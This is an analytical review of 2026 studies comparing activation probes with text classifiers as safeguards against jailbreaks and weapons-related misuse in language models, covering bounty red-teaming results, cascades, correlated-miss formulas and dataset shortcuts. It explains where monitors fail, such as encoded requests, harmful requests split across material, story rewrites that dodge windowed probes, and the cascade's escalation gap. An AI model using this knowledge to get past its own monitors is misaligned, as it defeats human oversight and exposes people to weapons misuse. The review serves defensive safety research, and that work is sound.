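Text classifiers still do badly on encoded requests. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 classifiers with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on ten kinds of attack, and encoding lowered performance most. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, a classifier designed around reasoning, had an F1 score of 86.1 on replies overall but only 35.2 on replies to encoded requests. PolyGuard-8B fell from 84.2 to 29.9. Part of the drop could come from having fewer harmful replies to detect, since models may often fail to give harmful answers to requests they can barely decode, and F1 tends to be lower when few items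 are harmful.

The correct labels in this test came mostly from a majority vote of three much larger language models, which also saw only the text. A low score therefore means that a small classifier often disagreed with the large models about the same text. This suggests that the small classifiers scored low because they were less capable rather than because they lacked access to activations, although the study does not separately measure how well the large models decoded the requests.

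Larger classifiers scored higher, but the gain varied. PolyGuard's F1 on replies rose from 68.7 to 84.2 between its 0.5- and 8-billion-parameter versions, while Qwen3Guard gained only about two points between its 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter versions. A classifier that can decode everything the protected model can may need to be about as capable, and perhaps about as expensive.

### Judging the reply together with the request

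A text classifier can also run after the protected model has done some of the decoding. Anthropic's earlier defense used one classifier to check the request and a smaller one to check only the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found that the output classifier missed replies in code, and that attackers could get past the input classifier by spreading pieces of a harmful request through harmless material.

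The researchers' repair was an exchange classifier, which judges the request first and then keeps judging the exchange as the reply grows. It also helped catch split requests, which often became detectable once the model began to answer, because the answer had to put the pieces together. It needed no access to activations and no special training, since the researchers used their existing input classifier unchanged.

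In a bounty program, outside attackers tested the defenses by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk finding if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The table also includes a later text-only system, in which a small exchange classifier passed suspicious conversations to a larger one.

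| Text-only system | High-risk findings | Attack queries | Findings per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The exchange classifier halved the rate of findings, but attackers made only two findings against it in 226,000 queries. At the old rate, they would have made about four, and they would have made two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The later system makes the improvement more credible, because attackers made seven findings against the two exchange systems combined in 795,000 queries, compared with about 15 expected at the old rate. However, the researchers changed the bounties and half of the questions before testing the later system.

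The exchange classifier also seemed to make the worst attacks harder to find. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, and they took a reported average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. In the first week after deployment, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of real requests, compared with 0.073% for the old system, so the improvement did not come from blocking more ordinary traffic.

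It is less clear how much of the gain came from judging the request and reply together. The exchange classifier was also larger and more capable than the old output classifier. The protected model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first test to Claude Opus 4 in the second. The researchers doubt that this change mattered much, because earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. Probes can also score replies, so judging the whole exchange is not unique to text classifiers.

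### Probes and text classifiers on the same replies

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares the two approaches most directly. The researchers had Qwen2.5-32B answer harmful requests under two known jailbreaks, and tested detectors on 346 harmful and 483 safe replies. The detectors included four probes on one of the model's layers and two text classifiers. The researchers fine-tuned one classifier, which has seven billion parameters, on the same number of examples as the probes, from the same source. They tested the other, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, as released.

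The probes differ in how they combine tokens. One averages the activations, one uses only the last token, and one learns how much weight to give each token. The rolling probe takes the highest average score over any 16 consecutive tokens.

Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of harmful replies caught, then the percentage of safe replies flagged. The first two pairs are for complete replies, with thresholds meant to flag 1% and 5% of safe replies. The third pair is for detection while the model is still writing.

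| Detector | AUC | 1% target | 5% target | While writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.982 | 89.6 / 3.9 | 98.6 / 19.0 | 90.8 / 8.1 |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 73.7 / 2.5 | 95.4 / 10.4 | 61.8 / 14.5 |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8 / 6.8 | 96.2 / 12.2 | 91.3 / 1.7 |
| Learned-weight probe | 0.965 | 85.5 / 3.9 | 96.8 / 14.5 | 82.4 / 4.7 |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | 0.995 | 92.8 / 0.2 | 98.3 / 6.2 | 57.5 / 16.3 |
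| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1 / 2.1 | 96.8 / 5.6 | 94.8 / 5.8 |

On complete replies, both text classifiers had a higher AUC than every probe. The difference is small, but it matters at low false positive rates. At the 1% false positive target, the rolling probe and the fine-tuned text classifier caught the same share of harmful replies, but the probe flagged about 33 of the 483 safe replies and the text classifier flagged one. At the 5% target, the averaging probe had the highest detection rate in the table, 98.6%, but it also flagged almost a fifth of safe replies.

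The actual false positive rates missed their targets because the researchers set the thresholds using only 51 safe replies. One reply is about 2% of that sample, so they could not precisely set a threshold for a 1% rate. AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold, so it is the safer basis for comparison here.

The ranking changed when the detectors had to judge replies as the model wrote them. The rolling probe caught 91.3% of harmful replies and raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe ones, far better than the fine-tuned text classifier on both counts. The text classifier had been trained on complete replies, which may explain why it did so badly on partial ones. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard caught slightly more harmful replies than the rolling probe but flagged 5.8% of safe ones. Half of its correct alarms came within the first 3.4% of the reply, compared with the first 14.3% for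 the rolling probe. The researchers did not record where the harmful part of each reply began, so we don't know whether these alarms came early enough to stop it.

Probes might also have an advantage when a model reasons privately before replying, since an outside classifier may not be given that reasoning. Guan and colleagues tested this by trying to predict which of 1,250 attempts by a smaller reasoning model would end in a harmful reply. Text classifiers given only the request did no better than chance. The best probe, which used activations from running the request and reasoning through Qwen2.5-32B, reached an AUC of 0.696. When the text classifiers were also given the written reasoning, they reached 0.672 and 0.649, and they ranked different replies to the same request better than the probes did. A company that controls the model can give a classifier the reasoning as text, so it does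 not need a probe to use it.

### Guarding several models

A text classifier can be attached to a new model immediately, while a probe may fail after an update to the model it was trained on. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, then updated the models in 12 ways without retraining the probes. Storing the weights less precisely did little damage to the probes' performance, but after fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes moved to distilled versions of their models flagged 38–68% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, up from 29–42% on the original models.

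Defenders can often repair this. Duan realigned the new activations with the old ones, without any labeled examples, and restored all 111 probes that needed repair in a targeted test. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, went further and moved probes between different model families. They ran a fixed set of several hundred texts, called anchors, through each model. They then described every new input by its angle to each anchor:

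angle = arccos(u·v / (|u||v|))

Here u is the vector that combines the new input's activations from all layers, v is the corresponding vector for the anchor, and |u| and |v| are their lengths. With 600 anchors, each input becomes a list of 600 angles in any model, whatever the size of its activations, so a probe trained on one model's lists can score another's.

On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUC. On two safety datasets, the most transferable probe had AUCs of 0.864 and 0.836, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for probes trained on the same model. Llama Guard 3 supplied the labels for both datasets, so the probes learned to imitate a text classifier that would have needed no transfer.

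Text classifiers lose accuracy on unfamiliar models too, because different models write different replies. When Guan and colleagues tested text classifiers on replies from two smaller models, Qwen3Guard's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.978 on one model and 0.916 on the other, and the fine-tuned classifier's fell from 0.995 to 0.968 and 0.955. A defender can reuse a text classifier without retraining it, but should still check its threshold on the new model.

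### Cost and delay

The strongest practical objection to text classifiers is the computation and delay they add. Kramár and colleagues note that separate classifiers are now standard for the most capable models but can add significantly to both. Guan and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard needs about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe.

That ratio is so large mainly because the probe uses almost no compute. Qwen3Guard has about an eighth as many parameters as the model it was guarding, so it would add roughly an eighth to the compute needed to run that model. Anthropic earlier estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet would add about 25%. A company might accept such increases for requests about biological weapons but not for every conversation.

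The delay a text classifier adds depends partly on whether it checks the request or the reply. A small classifier can check the request while the protected model is processing it, without delaying the first word of the reply. When it checks the reply, it is always at least one step behind the model, whereas a probe can score each token as the model produces it. A classifier that reasons before classifying takes longer still.

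Using text classifiers in sequence reduces the compute they need. In the two-classifier system in the table of attack findings, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and passed on only about a tenth of the traffic. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. The risk is that an attacker who can reliably get past the small classifier never has to get past the large one.

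## The case for using both: detectors that miss different attacks

A defender can use both a probe and a text classifier. A probe takes almost no compute to run, so it is worth adding even if it is the weaker of the two, provided it catches some attacks that the classifier misses.

A probe and a separate text classifier may miss different attacks. A persuasive framing that fools the probe may not fool the classifier, and an encoded request that a small classifier cannot decode may still be clear to the protected model. An attacker facing both needs a single prompt that evades both. But the two may also miss some of the same attacks, because developers often train them on the same examples and some harmful requests are so close to legitimate ones that any detector will struggle with them.

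### When a second detector helps

Suppose one detector misses a share p₁ of attacks, another misses a share p₂, and the system blocks a request if either detector flags it. An attack gets through only if both miss it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the share of attacks that do:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and positive if an attack that gets past one detector is more likely than usual to get past the other.

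If each detector misses 10% of attacks, p₁p₂ is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. With ρ = 0, 1% of attacks get past both. With ρ = 0.5, the rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. With ρ = 1, it is 10% and the second detector adds nothing. The second detector therefore catches 90% of what the first one misses if their misses are independent, but only 45% if ρ is 0.5.

Adding a second detector reduces misses even if its misses are correlated with the first's, but it also adds false positives. Two detectors that each flag 0.1% of harmless requests will together flag between 0.1% and 0.2%, depending on how much their false positives overlap. To compare the pair fairly with a single detector, we therefore have to raise the thresholds until the pair flags 0.1%, which somewhat increases the miss rates p₁ and p₂.

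False positives can add up quickly as a system adds safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* combined seven safeguards, including two probes and a text classifier, around an older open model. With any single safeguard, the system refused at most 39% of 100 harmless prompts. With all seven, it refused 83%, including 23 prompts that it had answered under each safeguard alone. Two of the seven change the prompt or the model's instructions, which probably explains most of those 23. A probe and a text classifier change neither, so they should not interact in this way.

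The formula also requires both miss rates and ρ to come from the same attacks. A ρ measured on one set of attacks may not hold for another, and an attacker who searches for prompts that get past both detectors is trying to make ρ as high as possible.

### How Anthropic's probe works

Anthropic has published the most detailed test of a combined system. To score an exchange continuously while the model wrote its reply, Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer at each token into one vector, h. A linear probe then computed the logit w·h + b.

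For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, joining all the layers gives a vector with about 188,000 entries. Even so, a text classifier with four billion parameters needs roughly 21,000 times as much computation per token as a probe that reads this vector.

The probe then averages its logits over the latest 16 tokens, so evidence of harm has to persist for a while. Otherwise, one token with an extremely high score could block a harmless reply. After training, the researchers replace the 16-token window with a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then has to store only one number between tokens.

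Training is harder because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to score unfinished ones. Two exchanges might open with the same innocent chemistry question, then one moves on to weapons and the other to homework. The same opening is then labeled "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other. A standard loss that counted every token equally would push the probe toward a score of 0.5 on the opening, although nothing in it is harmful.

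The researchers' solution is to weight each position in the exchange by the probe's own averaged logit there, z̄ₜ:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

loss = Σₜ wₜ · CE(y, sigmoid(z̄ₜ))

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty, which grows as the probe becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favor high logits, and the researchers set it to 1.

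For example, suppose the averaged logits at three points in an exchange are −4, −3 and 3. The weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997, so almost all of the loss comes from the third point. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.06, compared with 2.4 under equal weights, because the low scores early in the exchange add almost nothing. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 3.0, compared with 1.0 under equal weights, because the one false alarm gets nearly all the weight.

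This asymmetry suits a detector that has to judge text as the model generates it. A low score early in a harmful exchange does little damage because the probe can still flag the exchange later, but a high score at any point in a harmless exchange stops the reply.

### What the probe added to a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They left out anyone whose attacks were in the training data. The probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, and they compared it with two exchange classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third the size. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

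About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, slightly more than against the Haiku classifier but fewer than against the smaller classifier. Probes trained with only the averaging or only the weighted loss did worse, and a probe trained with neither did worst of all. Using fewer layers also let more attacks through.

The researchers then combined detectors by taking a weighted average of their logits. The probe and the Haiku classifier together did substantially better than either alone. Combining the two text classifiers gave only a modest improvement, although that pair costs more to run. Each pair still refused 0.1% of WildChat, so the gain did not come from flagging more conversations. They chose the weights using the test attacks, which could overstate the gain, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

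To find out why the probe helped more, they ranked the attack attempts by each detector's score and measured how well the rankings agreed. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's ranking than the smaller text classifier's ranking did. This is a little surprising, because the probe was trained on labels from another text classifier, which should have made it more like a text classifier.

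The rank correlation supports using both detectors, but it differs from the ρ in the joint miss formula. Two detectors might rank the easy attacks differently and still miss the same few hard ones. The combined detector's lower attack success rate is better evidence because it directly measures the share of attacks that got through.

It is less certain that the gain came from reading activations. Anthropic had fine-tuned both text classifiers from its own models on the same kind of data, so they had a lot in common. The probe differed from them in using activations, but also in drawing on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The study did not include a text classifier based on a larger model, or one from another developer with different training data, and either might have complemented the Haiku classifier just as well.

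### The production cascade

Anthropic's production system puts the probe first. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes, the probe scores every exchange, and if its score passes a fairly low threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision uses both logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the system escalates an exchange when the probe's logit is above −2 and refuses when the final logit is above 0.5 (both thresholds are invented). If the probe gives 2 and the text classifier gives −1, the final logit is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, so the system refuses. The text classifier alone would have let the exchange through.

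Now suppose the probe gives another exchange a logit of −3 and the text classifier would have given it 6. The final logit would have been −1.65 + 2.7 = 1.05, enough for a refusal. But because the probe's logit is below −2, the text classifier never runs and the attack gets through.

The joint miss formula does not describe this cascade, because it assumes that either detector can block an attack without the other. A low escalation threshold reduces the number of attacks that the probe fails to escalate. In a month of real traffic starting December 1, 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, while the full system flagged only 0.05% of queries for refusal. The probe could be wrong about the vast majority of what it escalated, because each mistake led to some extra computation rather than a refusal. This suits a detector whose main weakness in several of the comparisons above was false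 positives.

The system uses about one-eighth as much computation as Anthropic's earlier cascade of two text classifiers, and about one-fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% extra computation if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

Adding the probe did not reduce refusals and may have raised them slightly. Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for its first published system, but the two text-only systems in between refused 0.038% and 0.036% of real queries. The figures come from different periods, and the production system guarded a different model, so the small difference may mean little.

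A system with more parts also has more places for ordinary software bugs. During development and testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks, regardless of how good the classifiers were.

### How much the attack tests show

Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the production system over an estimated 1,736 hours and produced one high-risk finding, which took 30 hours. No attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight target questions.

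That is the lowest rate of findings for any of Anthropic's systems, but the counts are tiny. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the underlying rates, assuming that findings follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events.

| System | High-risk findings | Attempts | Findings per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32 |
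| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–21 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

The intervals for the production system and the single exchange classifier overlap almost completely. At the combined rate of the two text-only systems, attackers would have averaged 1.7 findings in 198,000 attempts, with one or none nearly half the time. If the true rates were 5.1 and 8.8 per million, even a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference would require roughly four million attempts on each system.

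These intervals probably understate the true uncertainty because attempts are not independent. One skilled attacker may submit thousands of variations on a single idea, and the result can depend on whether a few such people take part.

The systems also differed in ways besides the probe. The production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, while both text-only systems guarded Claude Opus 4. The single exchange classifier was based on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and was tested in the earlier version of the bounty program. The cascade of two text classifiers is the closest comparison because it was tested in the revised program and also used a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. However, its protected model and first stage both differed from the production system's.

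The lack of an attack that answered all eight questions is only mildly reassuring. No one in the bounty program found such an attack against the cascade of two text classifiers either, but expert attackers outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The results fit the more modest conclusion that Anthropic replaced most of its text classification with a probe and saw no sign that robustness fell. Similar robustness at an eighth of the cost would be valuable, but the data can't rule out that the rate of findings tripled.

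Anthropic makes the stronger claim that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. Neither test supports this. The 7,000 exchanges were a static test, and the attackers in the bounty program faced the probe and the text classifier together, so we can't tell from their failures which detector was harder to evade.

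### Probes in other deployed systems

Anthropic still relies on added classifiers for its most capable models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Fable as the version for general use, with additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that document, describes the two as the same model except that Fable has added classifiers. Neither description establishes that those classifiers include a probe. Kramár and colleagues at Google report that their work informed probes now running in public versions of Gemini. They also tested a cascade that passes uncertain cases to a language model.

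OpenAI first used probes, which it calls activation classifiers, in July 2026 in Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In higher-risk uses, a probe monitors the model as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. A false alarm from the probe therefore means a short wait for the user.

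OpenAI also uses probes to screen conversations by topic. If either a probe or a text classifier flags a conversation as related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, a language model trained to reason about safety policy decides whether the reply is allowed. Unlike in Anthropic's cascade, an attack that gets past the probe can still reach this model if the text classifier flags it, so the joint miss formula applies directly to the screening. But OpenAI has to run a text classifier on every conversation.

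On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the complete monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. The system card also gives separate detection rates for prompts and for generated text. It does not say how these combine, but if "overall" means that the system caught a case at either point, they indicate how much the misses overlap:

| Domain | Missed in prompt | Missed in generated text | Missed overall | Expected if independent | Implied ρ |
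|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.2% | 1.3% | 0.39 |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 5.1% | 0.82 |

On this reading, checking the prompt as well as the generated text halved the misses in biology but barely changed them in cybersecurity. This suggests that two checks in a deployed system can miss many of the same attacks, and that this overlap can be much greater in one domain than another. The table does not compare probes with text classifiers.

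The smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, has the text-based topic classifiers but no probes. The system card reports only one set of detection rates for the whole family, so readers can't compare Luna with the larger models for evidence of what the probes contribute.

Experts could still break the system even though it used both kinds of detector. In every round of testing before launch, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which are attacks that work across many requests. It often developed them within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Its testers had help that real attackers would not have, including the exact policy wording, live classifier labels and the safety model's written reasoning. OpenAI worked to fix the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

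OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) counts activation classifiers among the changes that made GPT-5.6's safeguards significantly more robust. It does not separate their effect from that of better coverage of known jailbreaks, which OpenAI added for the same release.

OpenAI kept the design for its next flagship model, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company trains the model's own refusals on biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards." This is an attempt to lower ρ in the formula, but the card doesn't report any measurement of whether it worked. Four private testing organizations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria, a much better result than for GPT-5.6. That improvement may owe little to the detectors, because the model itself had also improved. Without the added safeguards, it refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks,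 compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, gives a clearer example of one safeguard making up for another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version with its biology classifiers switched off rarely refused the requests in one misuse benchmark, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI later supplied an updated version that refused all of the requests even without the classifiers. The classifiers had compensated for a fault in the model's training, but they were switched on and off as a group, so the test can't separate the contribution of probes from that of text classifiers.

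## Which detects more attacks that were not designed against it

Static tests estimate how well a detector would catch attackers who reuse existing jailbreaks. Several 2026 studies ran the same static tests on probes and text classifiers, and which detector did better depended on the kind of attack. But few of these comparisons held the false positive rate equal, so a detector may have done better partly because it flags more inputs overall, including harmless ones.

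### Jailbreaks and stories in the Gemini tests

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with three Gemini models that read each prompt and classified it as an attack or not. One of the three was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, so a difference in model capability cannot explain any gap between its results and those of the probes.

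The judges' false positive rates are fixed. For the probes, the researchers chose the threshold that minimized a weighted error on validation data, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack. The table compares the judges with the probe the researchers selected for further experiments. "Lookalikes" are harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous breach happened.

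| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Stories missed | Ordinary prompts flagged | Lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.41% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 6.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.64% | 33.87% | 0.2% | 6.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.64% | 41.76% | 0.7% | 25.50% |

The researchers made about 17,000 jailbreaks by applying publicly known techniques to plain harmful requests. The probe missed far fewer of these than any of the judges did. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite 431 harmful requests as stories, and a grading model checked that the answers were still harmful. The probe missed twice as many of these as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

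Despite its name, the "Adaptive Red Teaming" set mainly tests rewording, though some search went into making it. An automated system tuned the instructions for writing the stories, and it counted a story as a success only if it got past a monitor and drew a harmful answer. If that monitor was a probe, the stories may exploit the weaknesses of probes more than those of the judges. Ten rounds of telling the story writer whether its earlier attempts had worked did no better than ten fresh first attempts.

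The selected probe flagged more than twice as many ordinary prompts as Gemini 2.5 Flash. An appendix allows a closer comparison by repeating the experiment with misses weighted one-fifth as heavily. The resulting probe flagged 0.21% of ordinary prompts, and Flash flagged 0.25%. The probe's lead on jailbreaks then almost disappeared, with the probe missing 7.67% and Flash missing 8.74%. On stories, the probe missed 69.61%, more than three times as many as Flash.

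However, this stricter probe flagged only 2.01% of the lookalikes, while Flash flagged 14.09%. So although the two detectors raise false alarms equally often on ordinary prompts, their rates differ widely on the lookalikes, where false alarms are most likely. A company with many customers who work in security might accept more missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms.

The results for jailbreaks and stories may differ because the selected probe relies on the short stretch of text with the highest score. Many known jailbreaks leave the original request intact somewhere in the prompt, but a story can spread it through the plot so that no single stretch looks very harmful. A language model that evaluates the whole prompt can still identify the request.

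### How much the design of a probe matters

The selected probe first runs each token's activation through a small neural network. It then gives each token a harm value, v, and a weight, α, and computes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens:

window average = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

The probe uses the highest window average as the score. It does this with ten sets of values and weights, called attention heads, so that different heads can respond to different signs of harm.

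Windows matter most for long inputs. The long prompts in these tests were more than 900,000 tokens long on average, and most of those tokens were harmless computer code. Suppose 20 consecutive tokens of a harmful request each have a value of 5 and the other 899,980 tokens each have a value of −1. The average over the whole prompt is about −0.9999, compared with −1 without the request, while the highest average over a ten-token window is 5.

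On these prompts, the selected probe missed 3.03% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.23%. The linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.13%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Text classifiers can also fail on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the same attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.7%, while Flash Lite missed 55.41%, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

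Changing a probe's training data can bring some of the same improvement as changing its design. An attention probe without windows missed 87.88% of the long attacks when the researchers trained it only on short prompts. When they added long prompts to its training data, it missed 1.34% of the attacks and flagged 1.17% of ordinary long prompts. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for such long prompts did not fit in the processors' memory.

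The probe's design also affected how many stories it missed. The researchers tested a variant of the selected probe that used each head's highest value at any single token instead of the window averages. This variant missed only 22.97% of the stories, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 20.65%, and still only 3.58% of the jailbreaks. It flagged 0.5% of ordinary short prompts and 12.75% of lookalikes, also close to Flash's rates. The researchers selected the other probe because this one's results varied much more between training runs.

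AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best, produced another probe after trying about 2,500 designs. This probe missed 27.61% of stories and 11.28% of jailbreaks, and flagged 0.1% of ordinary short prompts. It did much better than the selected probe on stories but much worse on jailbreaks, although both used activations from the same model.

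The selected probe's weakness on stories is therefore not a general property of activations. Its training set had fewer than 3,200 prompts, and none of them were stories or known jailbreaks. The judges had no special training for the task, but they could use what Gemini had already learned about stories and crime.

### Combining the Gemini probe with a judge

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. It lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, blocks it if the score is above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a Gemini model. Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, always runs the text classifier before blocking an exchange.

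The best version sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper version still had a lower error than Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. This suggests that the probe and Flash tend to make different mistakes, even though both depend on the same underlying model. However, the margins of error overlap, and the best version was chosen by its results on the test data, which makes it look slightly better than it would on new prompts.

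Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge gave worse results at every cost level. This fits the table above, where Flash missed fewer jailbreaks and stories than Pro, although Pro flagged fewer lookalikes. A more capable model is not necessarily a better judge when given the same instructions.

### Testing on a dataset the probe has never seen

In the Gemini tests, every test set differed in some way from the training data. Many other studies train on one part of each dataset and test on the rest. Fomin argues that this makes probes look much better than they are, because a probe can learn to recognize the dataset instead of the attack.

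For example, suppose all the emails in the training data are harmless and come from a company archive, and all the prompts about guessing a password are attacks. A probe could classify all of them correctly by telling emails from password prompts. It would then miss a malicious email from another source. Eleven of the 17 datasets in Fomin's main tests contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognizing the dataset was enough to get the right answer.

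Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage by holding each dataset out of training in turn. AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 for Llama-3.1-8B, and by 8 to 16.5 points across the four models he compared this way.

Results on individual datasets varied widely around the average. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain mostly direct harmful requests, but at the default threshold the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. It also flagged 17.4% of the emails in a harmless archive, compared with 0.4% of the prompts in a collection of ordinary instructions. Results also varied with the base model. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, while the one for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

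Fomin found direct evidence that activations reveal which dataset a prompt came from. A simple classifier could name the dataset from the activations 89.1% of the time, and 96.6% of the time when it used dictionary features. He then examined the 50 dictionary features that mattered most to a harm classifier and retrained the classifier without each dataset in turn. For each feature, he computed how much of its weight survived in the worst case:

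retention = minimum over datasets of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets)

If a feature's weight drops from 2 to 0.4 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.2. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, and 14 of the 50 features qualified. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since the share of shortcuts rose from 14% to 56% as he moved it from 0.3 to 0.7.

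Fomin does not claim that shortcuts caused the drop in AUC. Removing all 14 features changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so a developer can't simply delete one and keep the other. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried came close to closing the gap.

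Text classifiers can also learn patterns specific to their training data. In Fomin's tests, a small ProtectAI text classifier trained to detect prompt injections caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but only 8% of injections hidden in outside material, and it flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. Fomin did not retrain any text classifiers with one dataset left out, so his study doesn't show whether this problem is worse for text classifiers or for probes.

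### Probes against text classifiers at the same false positive rate

The detection rates in Fomin's main results come from detectors with different false positive rates. An appendix corrects for this by setting the probe's threshold so that the probe flags the same share of harmless prompts as each text detector. The probe was not trained on the dataset it was tested on. "Hidden injections" are instructions planted in material such as emails, and "extraction" means trying to get the model to reveal secret information, such as a password.

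| Detector | Harmless prompts flagged | Plain requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Hidden injections caught | Extraction caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
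| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

The probe caught about twice as many jailbreaks and hidden injections as Llama Guard but far fewer plain harmful requests. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, which an instruction planted in an email may not contain.

Prompt Guard 2, however, caught more than twice as many jailbreaks as the probe at a false positive rate of 0.4%. It has only 86 million parameters, about one-hundredth as many as the model whose activations the probe used. According to the paper's summary, probes led all three text detectors on hidden injections at matched false positive rates, but in its appendix Prompt Guard 2 is ahead by 17 points. Prompt Guard 2 may have done better because its developers trained it on material similar to some of the test datasets, whereas the probe was tested on each dataset without having been trained on it.

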